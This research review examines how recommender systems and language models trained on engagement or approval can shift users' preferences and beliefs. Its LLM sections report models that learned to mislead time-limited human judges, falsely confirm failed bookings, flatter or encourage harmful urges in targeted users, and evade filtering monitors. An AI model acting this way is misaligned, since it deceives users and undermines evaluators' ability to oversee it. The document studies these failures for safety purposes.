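| The user as they would have been without the system | Derek would still have wanted to be a poet, so the result is the same. |
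| The user at each moment, with no change allowed to how preferences would have developed | A therapy chatbot could not help anyone to change, and doing nothing may be the only option left. |
| The user now, looking one step ahead | The system keeps choosing clickbait. |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer may pick those of the Derek who wants to be a poet. |
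| Everyone the user could become, all of whom must find the system at least as good as nothing | Bob's two selves disagree, so the system may do nothing. |

The last standard, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the safest of the eight. It permits only influence that every version of the user would accept, so a single version's objection can block something that nearly everyone would call helpful.

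The numbers alone don't show which changes are legitimate. Suppose Bob hates his first exercise class, but it makes him love exercise. The values could again be −100 and then +100, yet many people would approve of the assistant that talked him into going. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a different example, and acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a preference about the change itself.

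*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that asking what a person would want with full information and enough time to think already relies on meta-preferences, because they determine which conditions make a judgement trustworthy. Asking people again later doesn't solve the problem either. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that designers would have to know why an answer changed before deciding whether to follow the new one.

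*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) combines several standards: people's values should develop in ways that are coherent, well informed and acceptable to the person on reflection, within bounds that protect against manipulation. Because the bounds don't depend on anyone's approval, a system couldn't escape them by changing meta-preferences. But bounds that limit how fast preferences may change would allow slow manipulation and rule out a video that persuades a smoker to quit at once.

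Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering compares two policies rather than two versions of the user, so researchers can use it to identify a system that exploits its effect on preferences without having to decide which preferences are legitimate. But the definition also covers systems that most people would welcome. A language app rewarded for long-run use might start with easy lessons because early success makes learners enjoy the language. If lessons had no effect on what learners enjoyed, the app would choose different ones, so its easy lessons count as tampering under the definition.

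## What is known about recommender systems in use

Kasirzadeh and Evans could recognise tampering because they had written the rule for how their simulated users changed. For a real feed, a researcher has to establish three things separately: that the feed changes what people believe or habitually do (influence), that this change raises the number the platform trains for (gain), and that the platform would rank posts differently if the change didn't raise that number (dependence). The evidence comes from companies and academics, who rarely measure the same things. Companies publish what their systems optimise and how much more people use the product, while academics measure political attitudes but usually can't see the training.

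### What the ranking formula counts

Most large feeds predict what a viewer will do with each post and rank the posts by a weighted sum of those predictions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give the basic formula for Instagram's main feed:

s(c) = Σ_j w_j p_j(c)

Here c is a post, p_j is the predicted amount of one kind of engagement, such as a like, a comment or time spent, and w_j is the weight of that kind. X also describes its score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements in the notes to its source code. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* dates the code's release to January 2026.

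Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 5. A holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.15. A rant about cyclists, with chances of 6% and 3%, scores 0.21 and ranks first. If both weights were 1, the photo would rank first, with a score of 0.11 to the rant's 0.09.

This sum has no term for viewers' later behavior, but Meta takes that behavior into account when it tunes the weights through live experiments. For most of the additions that Chen and colleagues studied, the main test was the number of sessions, because each session is a separate decision to come back. When the formula included two terms for sharing posts outside Instagram, viewers shared 59% more posts that way and started 0.088% more sessions than when it had neither. Meta's tuning therefore resembles the outer process in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, which selected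 among short-sighted learners by their later results.

Such gains are tiny, and some fade. One term raised sessions by 0.066% at launch but had no measurable effect on them eight weeks later, after Meta had retuned the weights around it. But large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. A typical problem for these companies is to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a ranking change will affect daily users in six months, a much longer horizon than the formula's.

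### Reinforcement learning and return visits

Companies still commonly train a recommender system to predict short-term engagement and show whatever scores highest, as *Impatient Bandits* (2025) explains. Using reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a system take longer-term effects into account. The Chinese video company Kuaishou uses it to train OneRec, which proposes 512 videos at a time for a sampled user. A second network predicts how the user would engage with each video, and training makes OneRec more likely to propose those that score above average. The reward described in *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) adds nothing to a video's score for making the user more interested in the next one.

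According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), YouTube's 2019 reinforcement learner was only one of several systems that nominated videos for a separate model to rank, and YouTube judged it by how long people spent watching.

Kuaishou has also launched a system with a much longer horizon. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) describes training it to minimise the total time between a user's sessions, and reports that it raised retention and daily use. If a user who normally returns after 24 hours comes back after 20, the system gets the same credit for those four hours whether the videos were better or the user has picked up a habit of checking the app at lunch.

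Spotify's *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) starts from the hypothesis that recommendations help listeners form routines, such as playing every new episode of a podcast. The company's podcast recommender ranks shows by combining the chance that a listener will try a show with a forecast of how strong the resulting habit will be. Many listeners would welcome the habit, but a system that ranks shows this way benefits from changing its users.

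### Experiments on political attitudes

The best evidence that a commercial feed changes opinions comes from X. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

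| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

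The effects of turning the algorithm on were all statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of turning it off were significant. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed.

A small sample doesn't explain the missing reversal, because the group that started on the algorithm was three times as large, and its estimate for all attitudes, 0.02 with a standard error of about 0.02, is inconsistent with a swing back of 0.12. The reversal is missing partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them. Even the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm now contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Some of the persistence therefore comes from the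 list of accounts a person follows, and would continue even if the person's views were easy to change back. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from others in ways that the survey didn't measure.

The best-known null result comes from the 2020 US election, when researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users saw a different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Related studies of like-minded content and amplified political news on Meta's platforms found no effect either. The feed experiment tested turning an algorithm off, as half of the X experiment did, so it can't rule out an effect from people's first months or years on the feed. Meta's ranking may also have had less political effect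 than X's.

Feelings towards the other party didn't change in the X experiment, but they can change when researchers alter the feed more selectively. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to re-rank people's X feeds in a ten-day study, which 1,256 participants completed. The first three days were without changes. For the next week, the extension moved political posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. A language model identified these posts, which normally made up about a tenth of the feed.

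Compared with participants whose feed was unchanged, those who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees cooler. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. However, both confidence intervals come close to zero. The final survey also took place the day after the experiment, so the shifts may not have lasted.

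The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is good evidence that the posts people see influence them, but not that a platform gains from this influence. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and conclude that any effect was probably small, but their data don't rule out a large one. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group. If real, a doubling would matter a great deal to a platform. However, visits per day were slightly lower in both treated groups.

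### Posts that win on immediate clicks

Many people infer from divisive feeds that the algorithm makes users more divided because division is profitable. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides the most careful evidence that Twitter's algorithm amplifies divisive content. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which ones the algorithm had chosen.

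The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political groups (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17). Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones, so its choice of political tweets did not simply follow users' stated preferences.

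A recommender system can favor angry tweets even if it gains nothing from changing its readers. If a furious tweet has a 5% chance of a reply and a calm one has a 3% chance, a system that ranks tweets by their chance of a reply will put the furious one first, even if readers' opinions never changed. Readers may still become angrier, but that would be a side effect of the ranking.

A willingness to lose clicks now, like that of Kasirzadeh and Evans's system, would be more telling. In the X experiment, posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, which is what one would expect from a system that collects engagement immediately. (This doesn't clear the algorithm, since a post can attract clicks today and also make tomorrow's reader easier to please.)

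Users' preferences also explain some of the divisive content. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what each user said they wanted to see, anger and partisanship fell. But almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

### Creators learn from the ranking too

A feed can also become more divisive because the people who write for it have learned what gets shown. Suppose a cook posts recipes and 2% of viewers comment. One day the cook adds an insult about a rival, 3% comment, and the ranking formula gives the post three times the usual audience. The cook does it again, and other cooks notice. A year later, with the formula and its weights unchanged, the cookery feed is full of quarrels and its viewers have come to enjoy them.

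A feed can become more quarrelsome because creators post more quarrelsome material, though from outside this looks as if the algorithm has trained its audience to like quarrels. A platform could check by running last year's ranking model on this year's posts. If the old model produces a feed as quarrelsome as today's, the change came from the creators.

Creators are observers too, and their beliefs about what the ranking favours bring the platform more comments. But the usual A/B test attributes little of this increase to the ranking, because companies generally assign viewers to the two versions and both groups see posts from the same pool. If version B encourages creators to pick fights, viewers of version A will see some of those fights too, so the versions share most of the benefit, much as learners did under context swapping. B's only advantage in the test is the extra comments it gets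 from ranking such posts higher.

Experiments on viewers miss most of how creators adapt to the algorithm. Milli and colleagues point out that if people have learned to write what the algorithm favours, their tweets also appear in the chronological feed, so comparing that feed with the algorithmic one would understate the algorithm's total effect. They raise this as a possibility but didn't measure it.

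### When changed users are worth more

Companies have better evidence than academics on whether a change in users affects the numbers companies care about, because some of their experiments last for years. Sigerson and colleagues describe a random group of Facebook users whose posts were ranked with fewer terms for quality, such as penalties for clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's.

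The most likely explanation is that people gradually learn what to expect from a feed and visit accordingly. Researchers at Bing saw something similar when they deliberately made search results worse. Users at first worked harder to find what they wanted, then lost confidence and came back less often. These cases come close to exploiting influence on beliefs, because users' expectations affect the company's objective, but here the platform is rewarded for earning its users' trust.

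Reversals like these seem to be uncommon. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This suggests that slow changes in users rarely alter the decision within two months, though users may still change often.

Nobody has shown a comparable gain for political beliefs. Turning on X's algorithm made people more conservative and increased their use of X, but a more entertaining feed could by itself explain the extra use. Showing that the change in opinions benefited X would require changing people's opinions without changing their feed, and then finding that they used X more.

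### Rewarding new interests

Pinterest has documented the clearest case of a recommender rewarded for broadening its users' interests. Its researchers studied people who had been visiting no more than once a week, about 4% of whom became regular users, and looked at what those people did just before the change. Saving images and exploring several topics in depth were among the best predictors. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes the resulting reward, which counts a training example twice when a user engages with an image unlike any of their established interests.

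In a live test at Pinterest, giving extra weight to new interests raised the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18%, and time spent by 0.15%. Pinterest assigned users at random to systems with and without the extra weight, so the test shows that the weight changed the recommendations. The link between new interests and long-term use is less certain, because people who are about to become keen users may explore more anyway. Pinterest's researchers chose to reward new interests, much as Aitchison and colleagues chose to reward being misjudged, so the recommender didn't learn the strategy on its own. It is also rewarded as soon as the user engages, whether or not the interest lasts.

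Another video platform, with billions of users, measured whether such interests last. It used a language model to describe each user's interests and suggest new ones. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports that the number of users with several lasting topics rose by 0.03% over more than 30 days.

A change in users' behaviour can last, however, without a lasting change in the users themselves. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) used a large randomised experiment to study a temporary campaign on a platform. The campaign changed what people engaged with, the recommender learned from this and rearranged their feeds, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. Some of the users' apparent new habits may therefore have resulted from feeds that still reflected what they did during the campaign.

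Kuaishou's system for shortening the time between visits is a better place to look for a strategy that nobody designed. Its reward covers several sessions and does not specify how to bring users back, so training could favour showing better videos, strengthening habits or creating a fear of missing something. All three would raise retention, so telling them apart would require a record of what users came to want and expect.

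## Language models trained on approval, sales and votes

A video feed learns from what people watch, but chatbot developers can also ask people to rate each answer. These ratings are a fairly direct record of what people believe. Many developers train their models on them, so a model's reward depends on beliefs that its own answers produced.

### Approval as a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People grade or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their verdicts, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. In outline, training looks for the policy π that maximises

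E_π[J(q, y)]

where q is a question, y is the answer that the policy gives, and J(q, y) is the probability, in the judge's opinion, that the answer is right. The developer would rather maximise how often answers are right, but a judge can only go by how they look.

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, and a judge approves 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64%. Getting 70% of questions right would raise approval to 68%. If its accuracy instead stayed at 60% but it argued well enough that the judge approved 65% of its wrong answers, approval would rise to 74%. Training on approval therefore favours the more persuasive model over the more accurate one. Gains in accuracy then earn less reward, because ten more points of accuracy would add only 1.5 points of approval instead of 4.

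### Human judges with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with human judges. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

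The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. They rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in a standard set, because evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
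|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. For programs, the evaluators' error rate rose by 14.4 points, almost exactly as much as approval did. Since accuracy hardly changed, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to programs that didn't work.

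The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. As a further control, Wen and colleagues trained models in the same way but rewarded them for being right. These models became more accurate, and evaluators approved far fewer wrong answers from them than from the models trained on the imperfect rewards.

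This control is good evidence of dependence because only the reward changed. It is weaker evidence for the questions than for the programs, because rewarding a model for picking the right answer does not train it to argue well. Evaluators often found its arguments so poor that they marked themselves unsure.

After ordinary RLHF, the model invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for one side, where the earlier model had sometimes defended both. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the standard set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its layout was clear enough that the evaluator could find the mistake.

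The programming result is a weaker example of the belief route, though, because the reward during training didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The model learned to pass a shallow check, and people who relied on shallow checks were then fooled.

### Picking out the users who reward flattery

A model usually has no information about individual paid raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on the average rater. But users reveal a good deal about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model does with that information. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on ratings from simulated users, which were also language models. In each round, the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

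In one setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. The simulated users could not see the failure, and tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. The false confirmation is an example of the belief route, since the user was satisfied only because they believed they had a ticket. The experiment ended before the user could find out otherwise, as a real customer eventually would.

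In another setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about urges to gamble, smoke, steal and so on. Most rated sound advice highly, but a "gameable" minority gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their urges. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' urges while giving everyone else sound advice.

An example shows why the minority can be so small. Suppose encouragement earns a reward of 9 from a gameable user and 2 from anyone else, while sound advice earns 5 and 7. If a chatbot can't tell users apart, encouraging everyone earns more than giving everyone sound advice only when more than five ninths of users are gameable. A chatbot that can tell them apart earns the most by encouraging the gameable users, however few there are, and giving the rest sound advice.

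The same chatbot behaved well with users who didn't reward encouragement, so they served as a control. Williams and colleagues also ran a version in which gameable users differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue. The chatbot learned to encourage the users who liked red. Liking red doesn't suggest that someone is easily led, so the chatbot can only have learned the connection from the ratings. In a third version, all users began with the same kinds of message, and the chatbot had to use the rest of the conversation to judge who was gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

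*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduces this targeting and contrasts it with the more common case in which the model can't identify the user's type. In theory, training then optimises an average over all types, so the model may become more likely to validate everyone, including people who are clearly in the wrong.

The therapy result shows how precisely training can follow a reward, but it is less clear evidence about changing beliefs. The gameable users already wanted encouragement and may have rated it highly without coming to believe anything new. The researchers also decided how those users would rate each kind of answer, much as researchers wrote the rules for simulated viewers of recommended videos. Williams and colleagues reply that the result requires only that a few real people rate answers this way, which is a reasonable defence of the direction of the effect but not of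 its size.

### Competing for customers and voters

The program that wrote posts about stocks could choose only their tone, because its language model did not learn from the profits. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained the language models themselves to win over an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 people with different biographies, who read two competing messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages.

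The table compares each trained model with the same model before training, so a win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference. The results are for the stronger training method, which also taught the models to predict what the audience would think of the messages. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, identified the false or misleading messages.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Misleading messages, before | Misleading messages, after |
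|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In the sixth, Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. The paper's best-known figures make the pattern look stronger than it is. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods, and the one that increased sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is small in absolute terms, from 1.66% of Qwen's posts to 4.79%.

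El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to human participants, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated audience preferred it 55.9% of the time, so the simulation predicted people's preferences well. The trained model's pitches probably did not win by deceiving people, because only 2.6% of them were misleading. Even if all of those had won, they would have added just 1.3 points to a win rate of 50%.

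The simpler training method gives another reason for doubt. It raised Qwen's rate of misleading pitches from 0.91% to 1.43% while leaving its win rate at 50.1%. Some of the increase may come from the extra training itself, regardless of what the audience preferred. El and Zou could have tested this by training a model on randomly chosen messages. They could also have removed the false claim from a pitch and checked whether the pitch still won.

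### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is an example from a released product. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal.

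An example with invented scores shows how an extra signal can do this. The primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.58. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but none of the tests that could affect the release decision measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable A/B test.

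That test was poorly suited to finding the fault because it measured users' approval, which training had just raised. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the A/B results are good.

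The episode is decent evidence that such answers earn approval, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused them, because OpenAI changed several things together and doesn't describe a version trained without that signal. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, notes about each user gave the chatbot the information it needed to target the gameable users.

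Researchers still disagree about how much approval training contributes to sycophancy in general. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which compares 13 versions of models from before and after such training, argues that the findings are mixed partly because of the usual measure. Researchers often count how many answers a model changes after a user disagrees, but this count also depends on how firmly the model held its answer.

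Suppose a user's objection divides a model's odds on the right answer by six. A model that was 90% confident (odds of 9 to 1) drops to 60% and keeps its answer, while one that was 75% confident drops to 33% and changes it. The objection had the same force in both cases, but only the second model looks sycophantic. The paper finds that later training changes a model's firmness much more than its response to the user's claim.

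### How far chatbots move opinions

The experiments above measure ratings and choices that people made soon after reading an answer. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, looked for a slower effect on people's views. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

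Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

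That conclusion fits the difference between results in experiments and in real politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people discussed policy in conversations set up for persuasion. According to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), AI systems moved views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli argues that no comparable effect has appeared in real politics.

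The 1-point result is a useful limit on covert political persuasion, but it doesn't apply to everything a chatbot might influence. The subject had to come up by itself, so the effect could be small because the chatbot's arguments were weak or because it had few chances to make them. The chatbot also followed instructions to disagree with its users. A chatbot trained on approval would more likely agree with them, and might make them more certain of what they already thought.

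People may be easier to steer when they use a chatbot to make a decision and have no firm view beforehand. In two experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people used either a search engine or a chatbot to choose an e-book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. They report that persuasion by chatbots nearly tripled the rate at which people chose those books.

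A small average can also hide large effects on a few people. If 2% of users moved by 50 points and nobody else moved, the average would be 1 point. If the three groups were equal in size, about 1,050 people received the covert arguments, and 2% of them is 21 people. Researchers would struggle to find those 21 without knowing in advance whom to look for, whereas the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to recognise such users from their ratings.

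Small effects can also matter to a company. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so an effect on 1% of them would reach 5 million people. More importantly, training and A/B tests respond to differences in reward far too small for most academic experiments to detect. Suppose one version of a chatbot gets a thumbs-up in 70.5% of rated conversations and another in 70.0%. With 1,000 ratings for each, chance alone typically moves the difference by about 2 points, so the company couldn't tell which version was better. With a million for each, chance moves it by about 0.065 points, and the company would reliably choose the first version even if its whole advantage came from misleading people.

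### Remedies and their limits

Users can rate a misleading chatbot above an accurate one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbots shifted belief substantially in both directions. People whose chatbot promoted the theory rated it more informative and collaborative, and came away trusting AI more, than people whose chatbot debunked the theory. A model trained on those ratings would have learned to promote conspiracy theories.

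Rewarding correct answers worked for Wen and colleagues, but it requires an answer key, and developers rely on human judgement mainly where they don't have one. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong answers with a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity. An earlier probe had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on models that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF. A detector's success on deliberately trained deception is therefore a poor guide to how well it will detect deception that training produces by accident.

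Williams and colleagues tested two changes to training. Mixing in standard safety examples, even as three quarters of the data, did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer without being much safer. (Those tests were already of little use here, since a chatbot that misled only 2% of its users scored the same as the original.)

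The other change was to have a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but less than the researchers had expected. In the therapy and political settings, the second model removed much of the harmful material, yet the chatbot could still learn to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The second model could see every failed booking and had instructions to treat hidden errors as deception, but it missed this subtler tactic, a weakness it shares with Byrd's spoofing recogniser.

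Telling models to be truthful has had mixed results. In El and Zou's experiments, misleading messages increased even when the models were told to be truthful. In Costello and colleagues' study, an instruction to give only accurate information made chatbots far less effective at promoting conspiracies. The results may differ because Costello and colleagues' chatbots were not then trained on their success with an audience. Later corrections also reversed the false beliefs these chatbots had promoted, which is encouraging for cases where somebody notices the error.

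Users can also protect themselves if they know what a chatbot is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a notice, shown before the conversation, that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade and its exact instructions. The notice reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the study's 60 British policy issues, while a simpler label had little effect. But the notice works by revealing instructions, and a chatbot that has learned from its users' ratings to mislead them may have no instruction to do so.

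## Finding manipulation in records, and the law's question of intent

If nobody told a program to mislead, an outsider has no such instruction to find and must judge the program by what it did. This is easier in financial markets than in most places, because exchanges log every order and lawmakers have already written rules against spoofing.

### What order records show

The most detailed market data that outsiders can usually get list the time, price and size of each order, but not who placed it. Suppose the data show a bid for 20,000 shares at $9.99, then a sale of 1,000 shares at $10.05, then the cancellation of the bid. This looks like spoofing if the bidder also made the sale, but like ordinary trading if someone else did. The exchange can tell which account sent each message, but it can't see the sale if a trader places the false order there and sells somewhere else.

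The simplest measures count cancellations. An order-to-trade ratio divides a trader's orders and cancellations by its completed trades, so a trader who places 50 orders, cancels 48 and completes two trades has a ratio of 98 / 2 = 49. Spoofers have high ratios, but so do honest market makers, who replace their quotes whenever the price moves.

Sequence recognisers, such as Byrd's, also use the order of events. They need labelled examples to learn from, which in Byrd's case came from scripted traders. Other researchers have labelled real orders by fixed rules about size and sequence, or used cases that ended in prosecution, according to *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, by Timothée Fabre and Damien Challet. Scripts and rules reflect only what their writers thought spoofing looks like. Prosecuted cases are real, but they include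 only the spoofers whom investigators noticed, and a program that learned from profit alone may not trade like any of them.

### Which order books a spoofer could move

Fabre and Challet need no labels because they calculate whether each order would have helped a spoofer. They trained a small neural network on orders for bitcoin and ether at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The network's 31 inputs are the gap between the best bid and ask, and 30 measures of recent orders, weighted by size, age and, for orders waiting in the book, distance from the best price. It predicts the average, spread and skew of possible price changes over the next second.

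For each new bid, the method calculates a hypothetical seller's expected cost of selling $100 of the currency, with and without the bid. If the seller also owns the bid, they risk having it filled and needing to get rid of the unwanted purchase. The method marks the bid as suspicious if owning it would leave the seller better off despite this risk. It applies the same test to offers to sell, using a hypothetical buyer.

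Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a quick sale saves the seller 6 cents and a $25,000 bid raises the chance of one by 6 percentage points. The bid is then worth 0.36 cents to the seller. If the bid trades, reselling costs $12.50 in fees. If the chance of that is 1 in 100,000, the average cost is about 0.01 cents, less than the bid is worth, so the method marks the bid as suspicious. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the average cost is 1.25 cents, more than the bid is worth, so the method does not mark it.

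Fabre and Challet applied this method to about 88 million orders placed over four days. Of the 8.6 million worth at least $4,500, it flagged 31%, or about 2.7 million. They say these orders "could spoof the market". "Could" is the right word, because the method doesn't show whether the trader who placed a suspicious bid was selling anything, and the $100 seller is hypothetical.

They also argue that the results validate the method, because the large orders it marked were further from the best price than other large orders (0.075% against 0.041%) and the price then moved further in the expected direction. But the method selects orders that are unlikely to trade and likely to move the price, so it would mark such orders even in a market without spoofers. The price movements do suggest that the network's forecasts are informative, but a real buyer's orders would often come before a rise too.

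The method is more useful for finding moments when an order book is easy to move, which investigators could examine with account records. It takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per order, so an exchange could run it live. Fabre and Challet describe it as a first layer of detection.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when spoofing is rare. Suppose 1 in 100,000 sequences is spoofing, and a detector catches 99% of spoofing sequences and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest ones. Ten million sequences then contain 100 cases of spoofing, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 honest sequences, so only about 1% of its alerts are correct.

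If investigators first narrow the records to a group in which 1 sequence in 1,000 is spoofing, the same detector's alerts are right much more often, about half the time.

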